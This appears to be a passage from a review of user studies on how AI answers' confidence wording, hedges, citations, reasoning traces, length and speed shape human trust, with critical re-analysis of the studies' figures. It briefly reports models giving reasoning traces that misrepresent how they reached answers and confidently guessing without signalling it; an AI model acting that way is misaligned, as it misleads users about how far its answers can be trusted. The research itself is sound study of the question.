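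Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a fairly even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85 percent of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, so readers who expected its usual performance would have been too confident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 51 percent on the full set of multiple-choice questions and 50 percent on the selected ones.

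In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to explain why they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, at three different lengths. The shortest version gave just the answer and how sure the model was, in about 9 words. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115. The 179 participants' confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made them more confident in the same answers, but no better at telling which ones were right (0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version).

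Longer explanations mainly made participants more willing to believe an answer, whether it was right or wrong, because most of them lacked the expertise to judge the reasons given. It can still be reasonable to be more confident in an answer that comes with reasons.

The instructions sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. When Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to be brief and unsure about a correct physics answer, it gave a reason for doubt and then endorsed a different answer. In another experiment, with 81 people, they tested a different way of expressing uncertainty by having the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less certain. The results were similar.

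The figures for matched wording come from a simulation. Each participant in the second experiment had seen a mixture of wordings, and Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" answers when model confidence was 0.65 or lower and "sure" answers when it was above 0.75. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes matching look somewhat better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.65 and calibration error 0.20, both better than with default explanations.

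Matched wording did not help participants choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. The man with the painkiller would benefit more from knowing that his answer is doubtful, because he can wait until the pharmacy opens.

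### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer from memory, and let them look things up. Three groups saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", on half of the answers. The third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...", on half. A fourth group had no AI.

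| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Beliefs about its trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Willingness to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, answered more questions correctly and were less willing to use the system than people who saw no hedges, but they did not rate it as significantly less trustworthy. The effects of impersonal hedges on agreement and accuracy were in the same direction but smaller and not significant. People without any AI did best, mainly because the researchers had chosen questions so that the AI was wrong on exactly half.

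The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no guide to whether the answer was right. People's reactions to individual answers reflect this:

| Accepted the AI's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
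| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Hedges made people more reluctant to accept an answer but no better at telling which answers were wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated as d′, stayed at about 1.3 with a first-person hedge and fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 with an impersonal one. These figures are rough because they come from estimated averages, but they are what one would expect if the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

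The first-person group seems to have done better because its members became warier of the system as a whole. They accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with no hedges, even when an answer had no hedge. Impersonal hedges mostly affected the answers they were attached to, reducing agreement with those answers by about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for first-person hedges.

Participants' explanations fit this difference. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7 percent blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 percent of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal-hedge group was more likely to think that the question was hard or the sources unreliable.

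Wariness helped partly because people could check the answers elsewhere. The first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. The trivia participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were not supposed to look anything up.

Hedging also helped because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had still reacted to each hedge the same way, an impersonal hedge would have lowered the share of correct final answers by about 9 percentage points, because people would have rejected many more right answers than wrong ones. A first-person hedge would have lowered it by about 2 points. People might react differently to a more accurate system, but the calculation shows why hedging every answer isn't a safe default.

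### Guessing and declining to answer

Hedges are more useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Mielke and colleagues that how confident earlier models sounded was a poor guide to whether they were correct. A model can also decline to answer when it would probably be wrong, and the more reliably it does so, the more reason users have to trust the answers it does give.

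Consider two hypothetical models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrong on 24 and declines 16, while the second guesses wrong on 2 and declines 38. About 29 percent of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with about 3 percent for the second.

Getting an answer at all is therefore a much better sign of accuracy with the second model than with the first. Someone who gets used to a model that declines questions it would probably get wrong, and then switches to one that usually guesses, may go on treating every answer as reliable. If a model often guesses, hedged wording could still alert users to those guesses.

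### Citations

A citation suggests that someone else supports the answer and lets the reader check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two functions. They invited 303 people to each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. These were either web pages that a search engine had found for that answer or pages from other participants' questions.

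Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The researchers added the citations after ChatGPT had written its answer, so the citations did not affect its accuracy. Searching for them delayed these answers slightly, which may also have affected the ratings.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points, and Ding and colleagues do not report a direct test of that difference across all answers.

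Participants could move the mouse over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only about 10 percent of the answers that had citations. They trusted those answers less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, because they chose what to check and may have picked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of low trust.

Participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, whereas the confident witness lost credibility on everything else they said once an error was exposed. However, participants may not have been able to tell from a web address alone that the source was irrelevant.

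People may also think they have checked more than they have. In the medical experiment, participants clicked on a source for about a third of the AI's answers, but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

In real conversations, AI answers often refer to outside support without giving users a way to check it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9 percent of answers containing checkable claims or recommendations referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. The real gap could be smaller, because the saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw.

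A hedge might encourage people to open an answer's citation. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this in a pilot study with six people. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some cited an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70 percent of the hedged answers and 30 percent of the others.

| Share of answers adopted | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
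|---|---|---|
| Citation supports the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Citation is unrelated | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Hedges led people to reject six more answers out of 60 when the citation was unrelated, and four more out of 60 when it supported the answer. That difference of two answers is far too small to support Sohn and colleagues' conclusion that hedges reduced adoption mainly when the citation was unrelated.

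Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile. When participants opened an answer's source, they adopted about 58 percent of answers with supporting citations and 16 percent of those with unrelated ones. Together with the totals in the table, this implies that when they didn't open the source, they adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated citations and only about 62 percent of those with supporting ones, even though they should have had no way to tell them apart. An unrelated citation also doesn't mean that an answer is wrong, and Sohn and colleagues do not report separately how often participants adopted right and wrong answers.

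A much larger experiment found that showing uncertainty can make people check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on relations within an answer, and on the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more without improving their ability to detect errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, although they didn't agree with the AI more. Marking relations or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers.

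These results conflict with the two experiments in which people checked more when the AI used a conversational hedge such as "I'm not sure". The form of the warning may explain the difference. A plain "I'm not sure" leaves readers to find out what is wrong, while a detailed display of uncertainty can make it look as though the system has already done so. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the AI's uncertainty information instead of looking for independent evidence.

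## Showing the model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. While the model works, a chatbot may show users the whole trace, a running summary of it, or only a timer or a moving icon. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1, an open model from China, gives access to the full trace.

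All of these displays suggest effort. Someone who watches a timer count to 40 seconds sees the system apparently working, as did the customers who watched the travel site list the airlines it was searching. Even a timer would give some information about correctness if models reasoned for longer before wrong answers. But a trace also contains claims and steps, and a reader who finds a mistake in them has a reason to doubt the answer. Showing the trace could therefore make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which changes c. It could also, or instead, help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which raises d′.

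A trace doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent the factors that determined its prediction. Such a trace can still be useful as an argument, because a sound proof shows that an answer is right however the model found it. But most everyday questions have no proof, so the steps are often claims that the reader would also have to take on trust.

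### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Before reasoning models became common, researchers studied the explanations that chatbots wrote to support their verdicts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups each saw one addition: Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. A fifth group saw both the passages and the explanation.

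| Share of correct judgments | Where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time, so its explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 59 to 74 percent, about as much as the passages did. People also needed only 1 minute per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when the verdict was wrong, people did worse with the explanation than with no help. Some said the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted it.

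The explanations were informative as well as persuasive. If giving the same verdict as ChatGPT counts as accepting it, d′ was about 0.25 for people who saw only the claim and 0.74 for people who read the explanation. It was higher still, at about 0.91, for those who read the passages. (These are rough figures, based on group averages.)

### Exam problems with and without a trace

Palod and colleagues tested real reasoning traces with high-school graduates. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and few participants could solve them. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgment.

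The study had five groups of 25 people, although judging by the percentages, two of them probably had only 24 in the analysis. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a short summary of it, an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
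|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the paper's table, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Their d′ was about the same as that of people who read arguments for and against. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

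Palod and colleagues also write that traces increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their results, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was lower with a trace (41.9 percent) than with the answer alone (47.3 percent, the highest of all five groups). Showing people an argument for the answer fits their description slightly better, because it led them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, though acceptance rose much more for right answers.

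The experiment is too small to show that traces help, either. The largest difference in d′ between two groups in the table is 0.42, and the margin of error for such a difference is about 0.5. The true margin is probably larger, because this estimate treats every judgment as independent.

In a later analysis that allows for differences between people and between problems, people who read arguments for and against judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only the argument in favor (p = 0.017). These are two of fifteen comparisons, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. A simpler comparison estimates the first difference at 7.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The later analysis found practically no difference in accuracy between people who read a full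 trace and people who read arguments for and against (p = 0.93).

### Traces that seem helpful

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for only 56.5 percent of the actual traces. They said yes for 83 percent of the arguments in favor, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer was produced.

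The percentages for traces can be converted back into numbers of answers:

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace seemed helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace did not seem helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Only 55 percent of the answers with such traces were correct, compared with 44 percent of the others, so a trace's apparent helpfulness was a weak guide to correctness. People may also have called a trace helpful because they had just accepted the answer. Either way, they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they did not find the trace helpful.

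### What arguments against an answer do

In both experiments, people who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only one side, but they also accepted fewer right ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.74 for one-sided explanations and 0.76 for two-sided ones. On the exam problems it was 0.44 and 0.54, a difference well within the margin of error. The counterarguments seem mainly to have made people less willing to accept answers. The fact-checkers who saw both sides also had no verdict from ChatGPT to follow.

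An example in the paper by Palod and colleagues suggests why. DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make with this kind of problem, such as forgetting a factor of ½. Similar doubts would apply to almost any answer, right or wrong. The counterarguments in the fact-checking experiment were sometimes more informative, because ChatGPT occasionally failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict twice, which a model better at arguing either side would not do.

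As with hedges, the extra caution helps only if the model is wrong often enough. With the acceptance rates that Si and colleagues found, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments only if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time. With the exam results, the threshold is about 64 percent. The threshold is higher when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The painkiller question may be such a case, since rejecting a right answer may only mean a night with a headache.

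### Visible thinking without an argument

Some thinking displays contain no claims about the question. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Some of them saw a panel with the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before it replied. The panel showed a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims, promising either empathy or expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. The chatbot followed the same instructions for its advice in every group.

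| Average rating | No thinking shown | Empathetic thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Expert thinking raised the score for understanding and trust, and empathetic thinking made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive. The differences in competence were not significant. Only one of the four questions behind the understanding and trust score is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, so the experiment can't show how much trust itself rose. It also did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

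Participants who saw no thinking also didn't wait through a five-second panel, so the wait could explain part of the effect. Several participants took the display as a sign of effort, and one said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Another said the expert thinking confirmed that the information came from what the chatbot considered reliable sources, but the researchers had told the model to write about reliable knowledge, and the participant couldn't check whether it had used any. Others were disappointed when a promising start led to basic advice.

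### Which mistakes readers notice

A reasoning trace with real steps helps only if people notice when a step is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment about a picture and a short description of a situation, along with the AI's reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had removed an important step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

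| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there. They may also have thought some of the missing steps were too obvious to mention. Six AI models also had difficulty noticing missing steps when Park and colleagues asked them to find the errors. The fact-checking results fit this pattern, since the most common reason people correctly rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong explanations was that the explanation contradicted itself.

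People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much (3.12) as people whose version had no error. Those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disagreed with the verdict may also have looked harder for a flaw.

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 percent, while agreement and trust stayed about the same. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these percentages seem to include the versions without errors, since the average for flawed reasoning alone would be about 58 percent. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

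Even an obvious mistake in the reasoning may have little effect on whether people accept an AI's answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people judge an AI's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Participants accepted 94 percent of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86 percent when it contained a mistake. A closing sentence about confidence in the reasoning had at least as much effect. Participants accepted 96 percent of answers when it expressed certainty and 84 percent when it expressed doubt.

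Calling the 86 percent overreliance would be wrong. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Many participants would have known that already, and rejecting the answer would have been a mistake. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference, although with groups of about 23 the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

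### Formats that help people find errors

Since a long trace is tedious to check, researchers have tried presenting reasoning in other ways. Lim and colleagues had 50 people examine GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some with a mistake added. The results for four of them were:

| Format | Located the mistake | False alarms | Chosen as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
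| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding mistakes, but each percentage comes from only about two dozen judgments. The false-alarm rates correspond to about 2 of 26 people for plain steps and 5 of 24 for a series of smaller problems, a difference of three people. About 21 of 22 people located the mistake with plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but the mistakes were not identical across formats, so some may have been easier to spot.

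In another experiment, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive layouts (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*). Students who read plain text located 66.1 percent of the mistakes, the lowest rate of the four formats, compared with 85.2 percent for students who saw the steps as a diagram with matching colors for the same quantity.

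The students also judged whether each solution was correct, and scored 85.6 percent with the diagram and 73.5 percent with plain text. These scores are weak evidence that students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine out of ten solutions were wrong and a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy, locating mistakes and response time, which looks like an error. The results of the separate comparisons between the diagram and plain text do differ across these measures, and students were clearly better at locating mistakes with the diagram (p < 0.001).

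Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to compare each number with the problem. Lim and colleagues instead tested formats produced by different prompting methods, which changed the text itself and sometimes added a plan or template to read. Structure may help readers when it places a step near the information needed to check it, but may hinder them when it only adds text.

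### What the reader can check

Grade-school arithmetic is close to the best case for showing reasoning, because any adult can redo a step. The exam problems are much more like the painkiller question. People who saw a full trace for the exam problems still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers, because a step in an integral means little to someone who can't do integrals.

Suppose the man with high blood pressure reads the trace behind his chatbot's answer. If it lists a different kind of tablet from the one named on his box, or calls the painkiller risky for people like him and later calls it safe, he has good reason not to rely on the answer. He can spot these errors without medical training. He is much less likely to notice that the trace leaves out the painkiller's effect on his kidneys, because he doesn't know it should be there. If everything he can check looks right, he may also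 trust the parts he can't check.

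## Do speed, length and fluency track correctness?

Experiments show that the speed, length and wording of an AI answer affect how much people trust it. A rational reader would rely on each cue only to the extent that it predicts correctness in real models.

### More reasoning and longer reasoning

Reasoning models are generally more accurate than ordinary ones, but the answers a model reasons about longest are often its least accurate, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. In this invented example, one model answers the same 200 questions with its reasoning mode off and then on.

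| Invented data | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Average trace with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 90 | 96 | 1,000 words |
| 100 hard questions | 30 | 60 | 6,000 words |
| All 200 questions | 120 | 156 | 3,500 words |

The model gets more questions right in the reasoning mode than in the other mode. But someone who uses only the reasoning mode finds that the model is right 96 percent of the time after a short trace and 60 percent after a long one. The long traces didn't cause the errors, since without them the model would have got only 30 of the hard questions right.

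Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every problem on five benchmarks eight times in each mode. On average, the models got most of their attempts wrong on about 37 percent of problems with reasoning off and 14 percent with reasoning on.

The length of a model's reasoning trace depends partly on how developers trained it, so a wait that is unusually long for one model may be normal for another. In *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025), a small reasoning model wrote 7,762 tokens per problem on olympiad mathematics and got 52.0 percent right. A model of the same size without reasoning training wrote 944 tokens and got 38.2 percent right. After training to be brief, the reasoning model wrote 3,410 tokens and still got 50.7 percent right.

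### Many attempts at the same question

Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and correctness. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions 16 times each. To control for difficulty, they compared only reasoning traces for the same question. In most of the models, shorter traces were more often right. This pattern was clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easy ones, some models occasionally did better with longer traces.

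A likely reason is that a model makes a mistake early and then keeps going. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that the long ones typically began with a critical mistake, such as a wrong approach, and that the model rarely recovered. Feng and colleagues also found that the share of a trace's steps that belonged to abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length did. When they edited those attempts out of incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used a model's uncertainty over the first 300 tokens to predict whether it would solve a grade-school problem, with an AUROC of up to 0.80.

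Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with reasoning models on visual puzzles. People who solved a puzzle spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed the same puzzle, partly because some who failed did little work on it. The models' reasoning traces were longer on failed attempts. The pattern in people may be one reason why a long wait can suggest careful work.

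Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang could not compare a model's repeated attempts at the same puzzle, as Feng and colleagues did. On a second task, about relations between things, the result for models depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors.

### How well length separates right from wrong

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, factual trivia and university-level subjects. The median length of reasoning traces that led to wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times that of traces that led to right ones, but many wrong traces were shorter than many right ones. Length distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

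Althoubi found that length predicted correctness much better on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model, and fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on the other four benchmarks. A user who has learned that long waits suggest a wrong answer on mathematics homework can't safely assume the same for other questions.

Length did worst on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC was as low as 0.52. Traces vary less in length there, and lucky guesses also limit how well any cue can do. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 percent of the time. If it is always right when it knows the answer and otherwise guesses at random, it must know 60 answers in 100 and guess the other 40, getting 20 of those right. A quarter of its right answers are then lucky guesses, which look the same as the wrong ones. Following Althoubi's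 reasoning, the best possible score is

highest AUROC = share of right answers it knew + ½ × share it guessed = 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875

The man's painkiller question also has a yes-or-no answer, so even someone who read the cues perfectly would sometimes mistake a correct guess for knowledge, or a wrong guess for a correct one.

Whether a trace's length helps predict correctness also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3 percent of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4 percent in its longest. For Qwen3 and QwQ, accuracy hardly changed with length. Judging from the percentages, each group had only about 45 answers. The Qwen3 result also conflicts with Althoubi's finding that length was informative for that model on the same benchmark, though the two studies may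 have used different versions of it.

Very short traces can also indicate a wrong answer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solves only some of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was close to or slightly below the average length of the model's correct ones. Accuracy fell when traces were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on the easy and hardest questions, because the model got nearly all the easy ones right and nearly all the hardest ones wrong.

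The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry problems, the ten best models wrote much longer responses when they failed. But the difference can be too small to notice. In *Mat-Pref* (2026), which concerns inorganic materials, wrong traces averaged 1,764 characters and right ones 1,712.

### When longer traces do better

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, found that longer reasoning traces were weakly associated with better answers. They gave models long academic papers and asked for diagrams of what causes what, which had 25 elements on average. They scored each diagram from 0 to 1, taking off points for missing or unsupported causal links. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 in the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with its longest.

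The correlation between length and score was below 0.2 for every model and statistically significant for only two of the six, neither of them Claude. The task may explain the direction of the correlation, because the models left out correct links far more often than they invented false ones, and a longer search through the paper could find more of the missing links. In a mathematics problem with a single answer, a long trace more often means that an attempt has failed.

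### The length of the answer itself

Many users never see the full reasoning trace, but they all see how long the answer is. Models without a reasoning mode write their working in the answer, and Althoubi found that on MATH-500, length distinguished their right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did for reasoning models. Longer mathematics answers from these models therefore deserve less trust. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, people became more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer.

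Answer length also changes for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 medical questions to five open models. Answers were about 45 percent longer when the question began by saying that a patient, a physician or a researcher was asking. Someone who mentions being a patient will therefore probably get a longer answer, and shouldn't take the extra length as a sign that it is more reliable.

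### What a slow answer is worth

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and that 20 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones are slow. (These figures are illustrative.) Out of 100 answers, 16 are slow and right, 10 are slow and wrong, 64 are fast and right, and 10 are fast and wrong. So

chance that a slow answer is right = 16/(16 + 10) = 62 percent

chance that a fast answer is right = 64/(64 + 10) = 86 percent

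A rational reader would trust the slow answer less. But it is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a reader who can't check it should accept it if accepting a wrong answer would be as bad as rejecting a right one. Speed is more useful to readers who can check some answers. Checking only the 26 slow ones would catch half of the 20 errors.

The example assumes that only reasoning makes an answer slow. The studies of trace length counted tokens or characters, but users see seconds, and several things weaken the link between the two:

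- Server load: a crowded server delays easy and hard questions alike.
- Hardware: a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 25 seconds at 200.
- Caching: a stored answer appears almost at once, however long the model originally reasoned.
- Parallel sampling: a system can run eight traces side by side and combine their answers. The user waits only for the longest, so eight times as much reasoning may add little to the wait.
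- Tool calls: while a model searches the web or runs a program, the wait depends on the website or the program. If the search finds a good source, the slower answer may even be the better one.
- Artificial delay: a designer can hold back a finished answer, as with the chatbots that waited according to a formula.

Some of these factors mostly affect what a slow response time indicates, and others what a fast one indicates. In the illustrative example, busy servers might make half of the fast answers slow, or a cache might make half of the slow answers fast.

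| Illustrative data | Slow answer is right | Fast answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning causes delays | 62% | 86% |
| Busy servers delay half of the fast answers | 76% | 86% |
| A cache speeds up half of the slow answers | 62% | 83% |

When servers are busy, a slow answer is almost as likely to be right as the average answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. A fast answer is still as strong a sign of correctness as it is when servers aren't busy. With a cache, speed is a weaker sign that an answer is right, but a slow answer is still less likely than average to be right.

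Even extra tokens may be unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Braun and colleagues inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting numbers into the reasoning of Gemma 4, an open Google model, before it answered simple questions such as what color snow is. The answers stayed the same, so a user would have waited much longer with no reason to trust them more or less.

### Smooth prose

Smoothness can't separate right answers from wrong ones if nearly all of them are smooth, but clumsy answers might still be wrong more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is right 80 percent of the time, and that 97 percent of its right answers and 94 percent of its wrong ones read smoothly. A clumsy answer then has a 67 percent chance of being right, compared with 80.5 percent for a smooth one, but fewer than 4 answers in 100 are clumsy.

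Wrong reasoning tends to stay readable. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models usually made their first serious mistake early and then wrote many more steps. Each later step was plausible on its own and consistent with the mistake, so a reader who missed the mistake would find little to object to afterwards.

However, wrong traces are sometimes less smooth than right ones. On Wang's task about relations, they repeated more five-word phrases than right traces of similar length and used a less varied vocabulary. The final answers may not show these differences, since a short answer leaves little room for repetition. None of these studies measured how easily the final answers read, so the figures of 97 and 94 percent could be off in either direction.

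### Hedges in answers

Hedges are a better guide to correctness than smoothness is, but many wrong answers contain no hedges. Sadi and colleagues gave their five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing something essential, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

| Answers | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
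|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |

Hedged answers were right 36 percent of the time and unhedged answers 60 percent, compared with about 56 percent for all answers. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, though its absence was only slightly reassuring. A reader who rejected only the hedged answers would still have accepted three quarters of the wrong ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

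The models also gave little sign of when they were guessing at information missing from the question. When that information was essential, they asked for it or declined to answer in about a third of cases and answered the rest. Those answers were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for complete questions. Yet the models hedged 27 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22 percent of those to complete ones, a difference that was not significant. If the man forgets to name his blood pressure tablets, he may get a confident answer that assumes the wrong ones.

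*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows that a model's stated confidence can be quite informative. It took the claims in each answer that two models based on their own knowledge and sorted them by wording.

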